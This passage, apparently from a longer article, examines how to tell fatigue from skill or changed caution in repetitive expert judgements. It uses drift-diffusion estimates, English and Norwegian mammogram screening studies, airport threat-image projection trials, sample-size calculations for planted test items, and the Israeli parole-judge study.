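Response times also include the time needed to see the item and move a finger. Researchers estimate this non-decision time separately, along with any bias towards one answer.

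Practice can change all of these at once. In 2009, Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues fitted the model to data from a 10,000-trial task in which people decided whether strings of letters were words. According to the follow-up, *Task-related versus stimulus-specific practice*, people became faster partly because they took in evidence faster and partly because they became less cautious. Their bias also changed, and their non-decision time fell sharply, which surprised the researchers.

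Lower caution doesn't necessarily make a practised person less accurate. Someone whose *v* has risen from 1 to 1.5 can lower *a* from 2 to 1.33 and still be right 88% of the time, in 0.34 seconds. The same may be true of some experts who speed up during a long session of reading mammograms.

### Two hours of work in the model

Boksem, Meijman and Lorist did not fit the model to their data, but their published averages are enough for a rough estimate. A simplified version of the model needs only the share of correct answers *p* and the mean and variance of the response times. With *L* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), it gives

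*v*⁴ = *L* × (*Lp*² − *Lp* + *p* − ½) ÷ variance

*a* = *L* ÷ *v*

In the first 20 minutes, 90.8% of responses were correct and the standard deviation of response times was 0.121 seconds, so the drift rate *v* is about 2.4 and the boundary separation *a* is about 0.95. The values for the other periods are calculated the same way.

| Period | *v* | *a* | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | 2.41 | 0.95 | 297 ms |
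| Last 20 minutes before the reward | 1.94 | 0.98 | 297 ms |
| 20 minutes with the reward | 1.92 | 1.00 | 268 ms |

By these estimates, people took in evidence about a fifth more slowly after two hours, while their caution hardly changed. The reward did not restore this rate (*v*), so people were no better at telling which response was correct. It shortened only the part of the response outside the decision, which fits the finding that the brain signal for preparation returned to its early level.

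These figures are rough because they come from group averages that mix easy trials with hard ones and people who became faster with people who became more accurate. Opposite changes in the two groups could cancel out. A proper analysis would fit the model to each person's trials.

Even a good model fit can't distinguish ability from effort. A person may take in evidence slowly because she is too tired to concentrate or because she isn't trying to. If she guesses at random on some trials and works properly on the rest, a model that treats all trials alike will probably also give her a low *v*. The model can show that the quality of her evidence is falling while her caution stays the same, but finding out why requires a reward, a rest or some other intervention.

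The model works best for decisions that take about a second, have a correct answer and come in large numbers. Boksem's participants each made between 3,500 and 4,000 of them. But the lawyer might grade forty memos in a day, and experts may disagree about the right grades.

The simple model also assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate and that the boundaries stay fixed. But during half an hour with a memo, she reads, looks up a case, drops one line of argument and starts another, so the rate at which she learns anything relevant will vary a great deal. If she gradually settles for less confidence, as people did in Ackerman's experiments, her boundaries also move closer together while she works. Researchers can build moving boundaries into the model, but they would need far more than forty decisions to estimate them.

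## Experts who read mammograms in long sessions

Items with known answers can show whether a faster reviewer has become more skilled or less careful. In breast screening, the answer eventually becomes known for almost every item. Experts read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. If they recall her, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. A cancer they overlook will often cause symptoms within a few years, and a cancer registry will record it.

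*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the records of 1,069,566 women in England's screening programme and the decisions of the 360 experts who read their mammograms. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 were diagnosed after symptoms appeared within three years. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, but the analysis used only the first expert's decisions, because the second could often see them.

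The table shows how those decisions changed with their position in the session. Any gap of 20 minutes without a decision counted as a break. The figures come from a statistical model, which adjusts recall and detection for the women's ages and whether they had attended screening before.

| Session position | Mean time per case | Women recalled | Cancers detected per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) |
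|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.7 s | 4.66% | 7.08 (6.75–7.44) |
| 20 | 64.4 s | 4.24% | 7.02 (6.72–7.34) |
| 40 | 64.0 s | 3.99% | 6.96 (6.67–7.25) |
| 100 | 60.6 s | 3.69% | 6.75 (6.38–7.15) |
| 200 | 55.1 s | 3.24% | 6.43 (5.76–7.18) |

By the 200th case, experts spent 25% less time on each woman and recalled 30% fewer. Those figures alone would give a manager reason to worry. "No recall" is the default verdict, creates no further work, and is correct for about 99% of women, so an expert who clicked it every time without looking would be extremely fast and almost always right.

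The detection rate shows that the experts were not simply passing women without looking. If the whole drop in recalls came from passing 30% of the women this way, the experts would have missed 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have found, and detection would have fallen from 7.08 to about 4.9 per 1,000. Even the bottom of the confidence interval at the 200th case, 5.76, is well above that.

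Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report no significant fall in detection, but their data don't rule one out. The figures in their supplement give a best estimate of a fall of about 9% over 200 cases, and are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The estimate also depends on what counts as a break. It is a rise of about 3% if a gap of 10 minutes is enough, and a fall of between 2% and 4% if only gaps of an hour or more count.

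### The vigilance decrement

The researchers had expected a clearer fall because psychologists had reported one in similar tasks for decades. During the Second World War, a British report found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more double jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

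Psychologists call this decline in detection with time on task the vigilance decrement. It tends to be largest when events come quickly and when people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. The idea has also shaped working rules, such as British guidance that called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes in laboratories that examine cervical samples.

However, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline and found only four from real work settings. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the experiments create the decrement. Mackworth's observers watched a dull display at a pace they couldn't control, and each double jump was over at once, whereas experts can look at a mammogram for as long as they want.

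### What moved and what didn't

Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the expert doesn't recall, rose from 95.3% in the first 30 cases of a working day to 96.5% between the 91st and 200th cases. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the expert recalls, showed no clear change.

The article gives sensitivity only in a graph, but the totals suggest that the first expert detected about 73% of the cancers found at screening or within three years. Some of the other 27% were tumours that grew after the appointment, so nobody could have seen them on the mammogram.

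Higher specificity can mean that experts have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or only that they have become more reluctant to recall anyone. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each mammogram gives the expert some impression of how suspicious it looks. Cancers look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The expert recalls every woman whose mammogram looks more suspicious than some decision threshold. Two measures describe this:

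d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d-prime, shows how well the expert can tell the two groups apart. The second, *c*, is the decision threshold, which rises when the expert requires more evidence before recalling someone.

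With a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 95.3%, d-prime is 2.29 (0.61 + 1.67, summed before rounding) and the threshold is 0.53. If specificity rises to 96.5% while sensitivity stays at 73%, d-prime rises to 2.42 and the threshold to 0.60. If specificity rises to 96.5% while d-prime stays at 2.29, sensitivity falls to 68% and the threshold rises to 0.67.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the threshold rose and reported no corresponding change in d-prime or sensitivity. Because specificity rose, d-prime and sensitivity can't both have stayed exactly the same. Either the experts became slightly better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without, or they found slightly fewer cancers, and the data are too imprecise to show which. In either case, they required more evidence before recalling a woman.

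Even the less favourable possibility is much milder than it may sound. Among 2,000 women, about 20 have cancer and 1,980 don't. A rise in specificity from 95.3% to 96.5% spares about 24 women an unnecessary recall, while a fall in sensitivity from 73% to 68% means that the expert misses about one more cancer, which the second expert may still catch.

The researchers estimate the benefit at 28,400 fewer unnecessary recalls a year for a programme that screens 2 million women annually, based on the difference between recall rates of 4.66% and 3.24%. This estimate assumes that all the extra recalls are false alarms. About 1,300 of them would be of women with cancer according to the model's best estimate of detection, although the confidence interval also includes zero.

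### Could something else explain the pattern?

Nobody assigned women to session positions at random, so the women at the end of a session might have differed from those at the start. The software listed women from the same clinic alphabetically by surname. Surnames can reflect ancestry, so cancer risk could conceivably vary along the list.

The researchers could check this because the data came from a trial in which some pairs of experts read the same list in opposite orders. Time per case and recall fell as the experts went on, whichever order they used. If women late in the alphabet had been easier to judge, the experts who started with them would have become slower and recalled more women over time. This comparison covers only the first 60 positions, so it is weaker evidence about the later part of a long session.

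Differences between experts could also create a false trend, because the experts decided for themselves how long to read. Suppose one expert always stops after 40 cases and recalls 5% of women, while another reads 200 and recalls 3%. Their average recall rate would drop from 4% to 3% after the 40th case, although neither expert had changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, so that the same sessions contributed to the early and late positions. Reading time and recall rate still fell over the course of a session.

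Experts sometimes put a difficult case aside and returned to it later, which could also distort the results. The main analysis left out 52,886 women because the first expert hadn't read their mammograms in the intended order. Including such cases did not change the conclusions.

Breaks were harder to measure because the computer recorded only when an expert entered a decision. A 20-minute gap might have been lunch, a meeting or a long phone call. The researchers tried definitions of a break ranging from 10 minutes to 8 hours, and time and recall fell under every one. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also counted starts after breaks as short as 20 minutes. A short break seems to only partly reset the decision threshold.

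Longer rest made experts slower and more willing to recall women, with no sign that it helped them find more cancers. The modelled detection rate was 7.04 per 1,000 at the start of the working day and 7.08 at the start of sessions after any break of 20 minutes or more. If tired experts had been overlooking many cancers, they should have found more after a night's sleep.

### Reading the same women in opposite orders

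The trial was an attempt to reduce the harm from a vigilance decrement. Its researchers had already seen a hint that performance changes after a break. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) reports their pilot at one centre, in which seven readers recalled more women in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10. The pilot was too small to examine cancer detection.

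If two experts both start with Mrs Adams and finish with Mrs Young, both will be fresh for Mrs Adams and tired for Mrs Young. If one of them reads the list backwards, each woman near either end has at least one fresh reader. The experts should also disagree more often when one is fresh and the other tired, which would send more women to the colleagues who settle disagreements and give those colleagues a chance to catch a cancer that one expert missed.

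Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether cancer detection changes when two experts read the same batch of mammograms in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres, and software randomly assigned each batch to the same order or opposite orders. Experts detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). They also disagreed about as often, in 3.43% of cases with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order.

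In most centres the second expert could see the first one's verdict, which might have hidden an effect. But the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed the first verdict.

The trial provides less evidence about long sessions because the median batch contained mammograms from only 35 women, which take perhaps 20 to 30 minutes to read. An expert who reads five batches in a row has already read mammograms from about 140 women when the last batch begins, so reversing the order of that batch hardly changes how tired she is when she reads each mammogram in it. The later analysis joined consecutive batches to study longer stretches of work.

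The fall in recall first appeared in an unplanned analysis within the trial. A single expert recalled 6.4% of the women in first position and 4.6% of those in 40th position, while the odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same. These rates are unadjusted and include the first woman in each batch, whom the later study often had to leave out. Despite this fall, the experts did not disagree more often when they read in opposite orders. The researchers suggest that two fresh experts may recall different women, since many healthy breasts have features that look suspicious to one person and not to another.

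### The Norwegian results

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* that radiologists detected fewer cancers later in a batch. They analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway, and counted a gap of at least 15 minutes as a break. Between the 10th and the 60th case, correctly flagged cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.9 per 1,000 readings, and modelled sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.7%. By the 200th case, they had fallen to 3.6 per 1,000 and 84.8%.

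The other changes resembled those in England. False alarms fell from 5.4% of readings at the 10th case to 3.9% at the 200th. Median reading time dropped from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th.

The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Between the 10th and the 200th case, correctly flagged cancers in Norway fell by about 10%, and the best estimate in the main English analysis is a fall of about 9%. The Norwegian study had nearly three times as many readings, so it could detect a decline that the English one couldn't distinguish from chance. The match could still be a coincidence, because the English estimate depends heavily on how a break is defined.

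The English study has the better record of missed cancers. In the Norwegian study, Backmann and colleagues had no data on cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so they counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, and left out any that both overlooked. This is one reason sensitivity looks so much higher in Norway than in England, where it was 73%, and the two figures can't be compared directly.

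In the Norwegian data, radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch, but only 3.8 after the 66th. When they read one mammogram by itself, with a break before and after, the rate was 47.7 per 1,000. Radiologists can't become that much worse in a few minutes. Backmann and colleagues think that radiographers, or the radiologist who had read the case first, sometimes told a colleague about a suspicious mammogram, and the colleague then opened it straight away.

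They left the first three positions out of their models for this reason. But a radiologist with several such tips might have read some of those cases fourth or fifth. The rest of the batch would then contain fewer obvious cancers, and sensitivity could fall even if the radiologist stayed just as good. The Norwegian study couldn't test this because it had no reversed order.

### Giving up the search sooner

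Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the changes with a model of visual search from Wolfe and Van Wert's *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010). In the model, a person examines one area of an image at a time and reports a target if the area looks suspicious enough to meet her decision threshold. Otherwise she moves on to another area, until she reaches her quitting threshold, the point at which more searching no longer seems worthwhile.

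A reader with a higher decision threshold dismisses more of the areas she looks at, while a lower quitting threshold leads her to look at fewer areas, or for less time, before she declares the image clear. Wolfe and Van Wert varied how common the targets were and found that people's decision threshold and the time they took to say "absent" both changed, while d-prime did not.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that something similar happens during a session, with experts ending each search a little sooner and requiring a little more evidence to recall someone as they read one healthy woman's mammograms after another. This would explain why reading time and recall rate fall together with no clear change in d-prime. They acknowledge that other explanations could fit.

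Shortening a search need not make it much less accurate, because experts look at the most suspicious areas of a mammogram first. They can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that something is wrong, and this first impression guides them to those areas. An expert who stops ten seconds sooner mostly skips areas that looked harmless from the start.

Some eye-tracking data support this. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed recordings of eight radiologists who read mammograms in sessions of about 50. Towards the end of a session, the radiologists spent about 0.6 seconds less looking at the relevant locations, but they took no longer to find an abnormality.

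The falling quitting threshold resembles the falling target in Ackerman's experiments, where people accepted less confidence the longer they worked on a puzzle. In a screening session, however, the standard falls from one case to the next, and it could fall too far without the expert noticing. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) point out in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* that people who search in real settings often know about the targets they find but not about those they miss. English centres review cancers that appear between screening rounds, but an expert may learn of a missed one only years later.

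Whether this counts as disengagement depends on whether the organiser cares about effort or the quality of the verdicts. The experts probably put less work into the 200th case than into the second. But if most of the work they skipped was unproductive, their verdicts were nearly as good.

### The same shift at a different price

Raising the decision threshold lowers sensitivity more in some programmes than in others. In an invented example, experts in two programmes are equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue, with a d-prime of 2.5. Those in the lenient programme recall 16% of healthy women and 93% of women with cancer, while those in the strict one recall 2% and 69%. If both groups raise their threshold by 0.2 standard deviations, sensitivity falls by 3 percentage points in the lenient programme, to 90%, and by 7 points in the strict one, to 62%. The lenient experts had been recalling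 nearly every woman whose cancer was visible, so the women they stop recalling mostly have very faint signs. The strict experts had been recalling only the clearer cases, and they lose more sensitivity because many cancers lie just above their original threshold.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this might explain why detection suffered more in Norway. They cite cancer detection rates of 8.8 per 1,000 in England and 4.2 per 1,000 in Norway (the article prints both figures ten times too high). The comparison is rough because the English rate counts cancers found by two experts together, while the Norwegian rate is for single readings. The first expert alone in England found 7.4 per 1,000. England also screens women every three years and Norway every two, so cancers have longer to grow between screenings in England.

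Norwegian radiologists wrongly flagged 5.4% of women at the 10th case, compared with about 4.3% in the first 30 cases of an English session. The Norwegian radiologists therefore seem, if anything, to have a lower threshold for flagging. This may be because colleagues in Norway discuss a flagged case before anyone recalls the woman. The two programmes could still differ in how hard the cancers are to see.

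Reading speed is another possible explanation. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, English experts spent longer on each case, so they may have had more time to spare. But Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the decline in correctly flagged cancers.

### Choosing when to stop

The English experts set their own pace and decided when to take breaks. The laboratory studies in the 2014 reanalysis suggest that this matters. The reanalysis covered six experiments in which radiologists and other trained readers judged sets of images, and it combined two of them. Time per case fell wherever it was recorded, but the effect on accuracy varied greatly.

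| Images in one session | Time per case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | −16% | +15 points | +8 points |
| About 50 women's mammograms | −23% | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −18% | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 100 chest X-rays | not recorded | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −9% | −41 points | +3 points (not significant) |

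The smallest gain in speed came with by far the largest loss of sensitivity. In the CT study, the scans moved past at a fixed speed, so the radiologists couldn't slow down for a difficult one. They rated 10% of the scans that contained a nodule (a small growth in the lung) as certainly clear in the first 25 cases, and 41% in the last 25. That is much closer to what one would expect from people who had stopped looking or could no longer keep up.

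The experiments differed in too many ways to show that the fixed speed was responsible. The CT session was also one of the longest, each case contained 20 images, and the reanalysis used data collected for other purposes. Some studies used only a few different case orders, so difficult cases may have come late too often. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening.

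Backmann and colleagues suggest that a batch of about 60 or 70 cases might be reasonable, while Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let experts read the mammograms of up to 200 women in a row if they wish. Experts who feel their concentration slipping can stop early, so the sessions that reach 200 probably come disproportionately from days when they felt able to continue. Comparing sessions of the same length doesn't remove this selection. If a hospital required everyone to read 200 cases without a break, tired experts would have to finish sessions they now cut short, and detection in those sessions could be considerably worse.

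## Airport screeners tested with inserted threat images

Screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers their experts missed, but airports have no comparable record. Hardly anyone carries a gun or a bomb in their hand luggage, and a knife that gets through security usually goes unnoticed. Many airports therefore create their own test items with known answers, using threat image projection, in which software inserts the X-ray image of a fictional weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag.

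*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a procedure in which software adds a fictional threat to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows her whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the image again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. Otherwise, a colleague searches the bag by hand. The software records every inserted threat, and the share that a screener catches is her hit rate. If her hit rate is too low, she has to retrain and pass a new certification.

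European rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they take a 10-minute break or do another job at the checkpoint. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory experiments on the vigilance decrement, though her only source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert.

### Detection rates during a session

Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used an international airport's records to track how well screeners detected threats over sessions of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser, they found that the hit rate stayed steady when screeners worked slowly. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

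Buser and her colleagues then ran a four-month trial at another airport. They randomly assigned some screeners to the usual 20-minute sessions and others to sessions of up to 60 minutes, which those screeners could end early if they felt tired or unfocused. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The analysis covers the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss the trial alongside their mammogram results.

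| | Up to 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 min | 20.8 min |
| Inserted threats per screener | 287 | 175 |
| Hit rate | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per bag | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |

The hit rates are almost identical, but this comparison could easily miss a decline. The average session lasts 35 minutes, and only 15 of those come after the usual limit. If the hit rate dropped by 5 points during those 15 minutes, the group's average would fall by only about 2 points. Hit rates also varied between screeners, with a standard deviation of 7 points in each group, so the difference between the groups has a margin of error of more than 4 points either way.

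Changes within the longer sessions are more informative. The next table gives estimates for a typical screener, calculated from the coefficients Buser and her colleagues published. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time into a session, and "slow" and "fast" mean one standard deviation below and above the average pace.

| Pace | Hit rate early | Hit rate late |
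|---|---|---|
| Slow | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Fast | 87% | 81% |

Like Meuter and Lacherez, they found a clear decline in the hit rate only at a fast pace. They call the hit rate at an average pace stable because the decline was not statistically significant, but their data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.6 points to a very slight rise. Whatever the pace, screeners also became quicker and sent fewer bags for manual search as a session went on.

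The two studies differ on what rate is too fast. The screeners in the longer sessions inspected about 7 images per minute on average, which Meuter and Lacherez would have classed as a high load. The quiet room may have helped, or the images may have been quicker to inspect. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that control over one's own breaks is beneficial in itself, and the screeners with longer sessions reported more engagement. They may also have stopped before their performance suffered. However, screeners gave a reason for ending early in 436 sessions, and they had chosen to stop in only 129 of these, so this explanation may matter less than the design suggests.

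The pace is also hard to interpret. Both studies counted the images a screener inspected per minute, a number that rises when the queue is long but also when she hurries because she wants to be done. Late errors at a fast pace could therefore come from pressure she can't control or from a loss of effort. Buser favours a theory in which screeners speed up and report fewer threats to save mental resources, but acknowledges that the records can't show whether it is right. The records contain no false alarm rate, because nobody noted which of the bags sent for a manual search were harmless.

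In her laboratory experiment, which did have that information, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, some with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline, and breaks did not affect it, although the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

### Why people miss rare threats

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people miss a target more often when it is rare. They used an artificial baggage task, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects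 trained radiologists and airport screeners.

When targets are rare, people's decision and quitting thresholds shift much as they seem to in long mammogram sessions. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer of the objects in each image, which could easily be mistaken for disengagement. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven ways Wolfe and his colleagues tried to reduce the effect of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

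Inserting known targets makes targets more common, which may improve the performance the organiser is trying to measure. Airports insert threat images partly for this reason, to keep screeners alert, and because the software runs all the time, screeners should still benefit when a real weapon appears. But if an organiser inserts known items for a month, finds that reviewers catch 90% of them, and then stops, that rate may not hold, because he measured it while flaws turned up regularly and someone told reviewers what they had missed.

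The size of this improvement at airports remains uncertain. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when there were more, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers did not give higher sensitivity than having two people read each mammogram. Even with inserted threats in 3% of bags, threats would still count as rare in these experiments, so the feedback may help more than the extra threats.

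The prevalence effect can also cause changes within a session that are unrelated to fatigue. Buser's laboratory participants did the task twice, once with threats in one in eight images and once with threats in half of them. She told them these rates in advance, but they still took time to adjust. Between the first and second 20 minutes, their false alarms became less frequent when threats were rare and more frequent when threats were common. Fatigue is unlikely to explain opposite changes in the same people. If reviewers are still learning how often to expect a flaw at the start of a session, an organiser should discard that part, or at least not treat it as a baseline.

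He should also insert known items at the same rate throughout. If he added more late in the day, when he expects people to be tired, the higher rate of targets could hide the decline he is looking for.

### How many known-answer items it takes

Suppose the organiser wants to find out whether accuracy falls from 90% early in a session to 80% late in it. He accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting the fall if it is real. If responses are independent, the number of known-answer items he needs in each period is about

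*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the early and late accuracy, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, so he needs about 200 items early and 200 late. The table shows how much the number of items needed depends on the size of the fall in accuracy. The second-to-last row uses the fall that Meuter and Lacherez found after 30 minutes, and the last row uses the fall they found after 20.

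| Early accuracy | Late accuracy | Items needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | about 30 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 94% | 87% | about 270 |
| 94% | 92% | about 2,550 |

No single session includes close to 400 planted items. The screeners in Buser's longer sessions saw about five inserted threats per session. At the same pace and insertion rate, a screener would have to work about 43 hours without a break to see 400. If one in ten of the lawyer's forty daily memos contained a planted flaw, she would need 100 working days to see that many.

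Collecting one person's items over many sessions is more realistic. At another airport that Buser studied, each screener saw an average of 345 inserted threats per half-year. If half came early in a session and half late, the airport would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting a fall in one screener's detection rate from 90% to 80%. This would show only how the screener usually performs late in a session, not whether she had stopped looking during a particular one.

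A few known-answer items can reveal a collapse in attention, though. Suppose a reviewer sees three late in a session. If she normally catches 90% of them, she has a 3% chance of missing at least two. If she has largely stopped looking and catches only 20%, the chance is 90%. Missing at least two is therefore strong evidence that she has largely stopped looking, since it is about 32 times as likely in that case. If she is slightly tired and catches 80%, the chance of missing at least two is only 10%, and she will most likely catch all three.

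### What an average can hide

Organisers can reach 400 items much sooner by combining data from many people. Twenty reviewers who each judge 20 early and 20 late items provide 400 of each. If their combined accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, all of them may have got slightly worse, or sixteen may have stayed at 90% while four fell to 40%. Shorter sessions for everyone might be a good response in the first case, but in the second, the organisers should find out what happened to those four. They can tell the two cases apart from individual results, since someone at 40% would get about 8 of the 20 late items right, compared with 16 for someone at 80%.

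Differences between people, which could have created a false trend in the mammogram data, can also hide a real decline. Suppose half the reviewers start at 95% and the other half at 75%, and everyone loses 10 points during the session. The early average is 85%. If the weaker half go home early, the late average is also 85%, because it comes only from the stronger half. The organiser therefore has to compare each person's late results with the same person's early ones. In Buser's trial, differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in whether they caught a threat, while time, pace, the hour of the day and the date together accounted for 1.8%.

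The calculation of 200 items also assumes that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. Someone whose mind wanders for ten minutes may miss every item in that time. If each person sees five items in such a stretch and the results for those items correlate at 0.1, the organiser needs 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many items, or about 280 in each period. Spreading the items over more people and sessions would be better.

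### Making the inserted items a fair test

An inserted item has to look real, or screeners can learn to spot the insertion and score well without searching for weapons. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a sample of such images, and Buser reports that about a third looked unrealistic. A legal reviewer might similarly notice that planted errors are always in the citations, or that memos with planted errors have a different layout.

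People also learn to recognise items that the organiser reuses. At the airport with 345 inserted threats per half-year, Buser and her colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years. The average hit rate rose, most likely because screeners had become familiar with the images. As more of them approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. Ranking them with a reliability of 0.7 required 92 inserted threats per screener in the first half-year and 205 in the last. Buser recommends replacing perhaps 10% of the images every year. Familiarity is a particular problem when an organiser tracks scores over a long session, because it can raise late scores and hide a real decline.

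Buser and her colleagues tested whether inserted threats measure the right skill by comparing them with covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real weapon or a dummy bomb through security. Across 1,194 covert tests, screeners with higher hit rates on inserted threats were more likely to catch the real objects. A screener with an 80% chance of passing a covert test would have a chance of about 86% if her hit rate on inserted threats were one standard deviation higher. This supports using inserted threats to compare screeners, but doesn't show that they track changes within a session equally well. Screeners passed 79.5% of the covert tests, which was lower than their hit rate on inserted threats. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation elsewhere in which screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons.

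Late items need to be as hard as early ones, because differences in difficulty can easily outweigh any effect of time. In the covert tests, Buser's model implies a pass rate of about 81% for the easiest tests with a gun and 35% for the hardest. If a few more hard items came late in a session, the organiser would see a large drop in scores even though people were working as well as ever. In the laboratory experiment, Buser divided the images into 12 blocks and varied the order of the blocks between participants, so the same images came early for some and late for others. An organiser could do the same with a set of flawed memos.

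The positions of the test items should also be random. If every tenth memo is a test, reviewers will soon notice and may read only those carefully. But with few test items, chance can put most of them in the first half of the session. The organiser can prevent this by dividing the session into stretches and placing the same number of test items at random positions in each. He should vary that number a little between sessions, or a reviewer who has already found two flaws in a stretch may conclude that she can relax until the next.

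Some of the known items should be harmless, because a screener who presses the button for every bag will have a perfect hit rate. Newer software can show images of complete bags, with or without a weapon, so airports can also measure false alarms. Similarly, if a lawyer flags more planted errors late in the day, the organiser needs some memos he knows to be sound to tell whether she is reading more carefully or just objecting to everything.

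## Parole judges and triage nurses late in a session

Researchers who want to know whether parole judges tire usually have only the verdicts to go on, because they can't insert invented cases into hearings the way airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the verdicts drift towards the default during a session, that drift is a reason to suspect fatigue.

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported the best-known example of this drift. They analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. Most of the prisoners asked for parole, and the rest asked for smaller changes, such as the removal of a tracking device. The judges decided 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. They ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After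 a meal, the share returned to about 65%.

Rejection is the default verdict because it leaves the prisoner where he is. Almost half of the rejections only postponed the matter, by about a month on average. Danziger and his colleagues propose that repeated decisions wear judges down until they choose the easier verdict. On average, a rejection took 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, while a favourable ruling took 7.4 minutes and 90 words.

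These averages also show that shorter decision times and shorter written reasons can be misleading signs of falling effort. If 65% of rulings are favourable, the average case takes 6.6 minutes and 75 words. If all rulings are rejections, the averages fall to 5.2 minutes and 47 words, even if the judge gives each rejection as much care at the end of the session as at the start. An organiser who notices that a reviewer's reasons are getting shorter should therefore compare her late rejections with her early ones.

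Danziger and colleagues had no direct measure of fatigue, and every break combined rest, food and perhaps a better mood. Rejections became more likely as judges heard more cases and as more time passed, but when the researchers put both measures into one model, only the number of cases predicted rejection. They take this as a hint that making decisions tires judges more than the passing of time does, but it is weak evidence because the two measures are closely correlated (0.72).

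### Which cases came last

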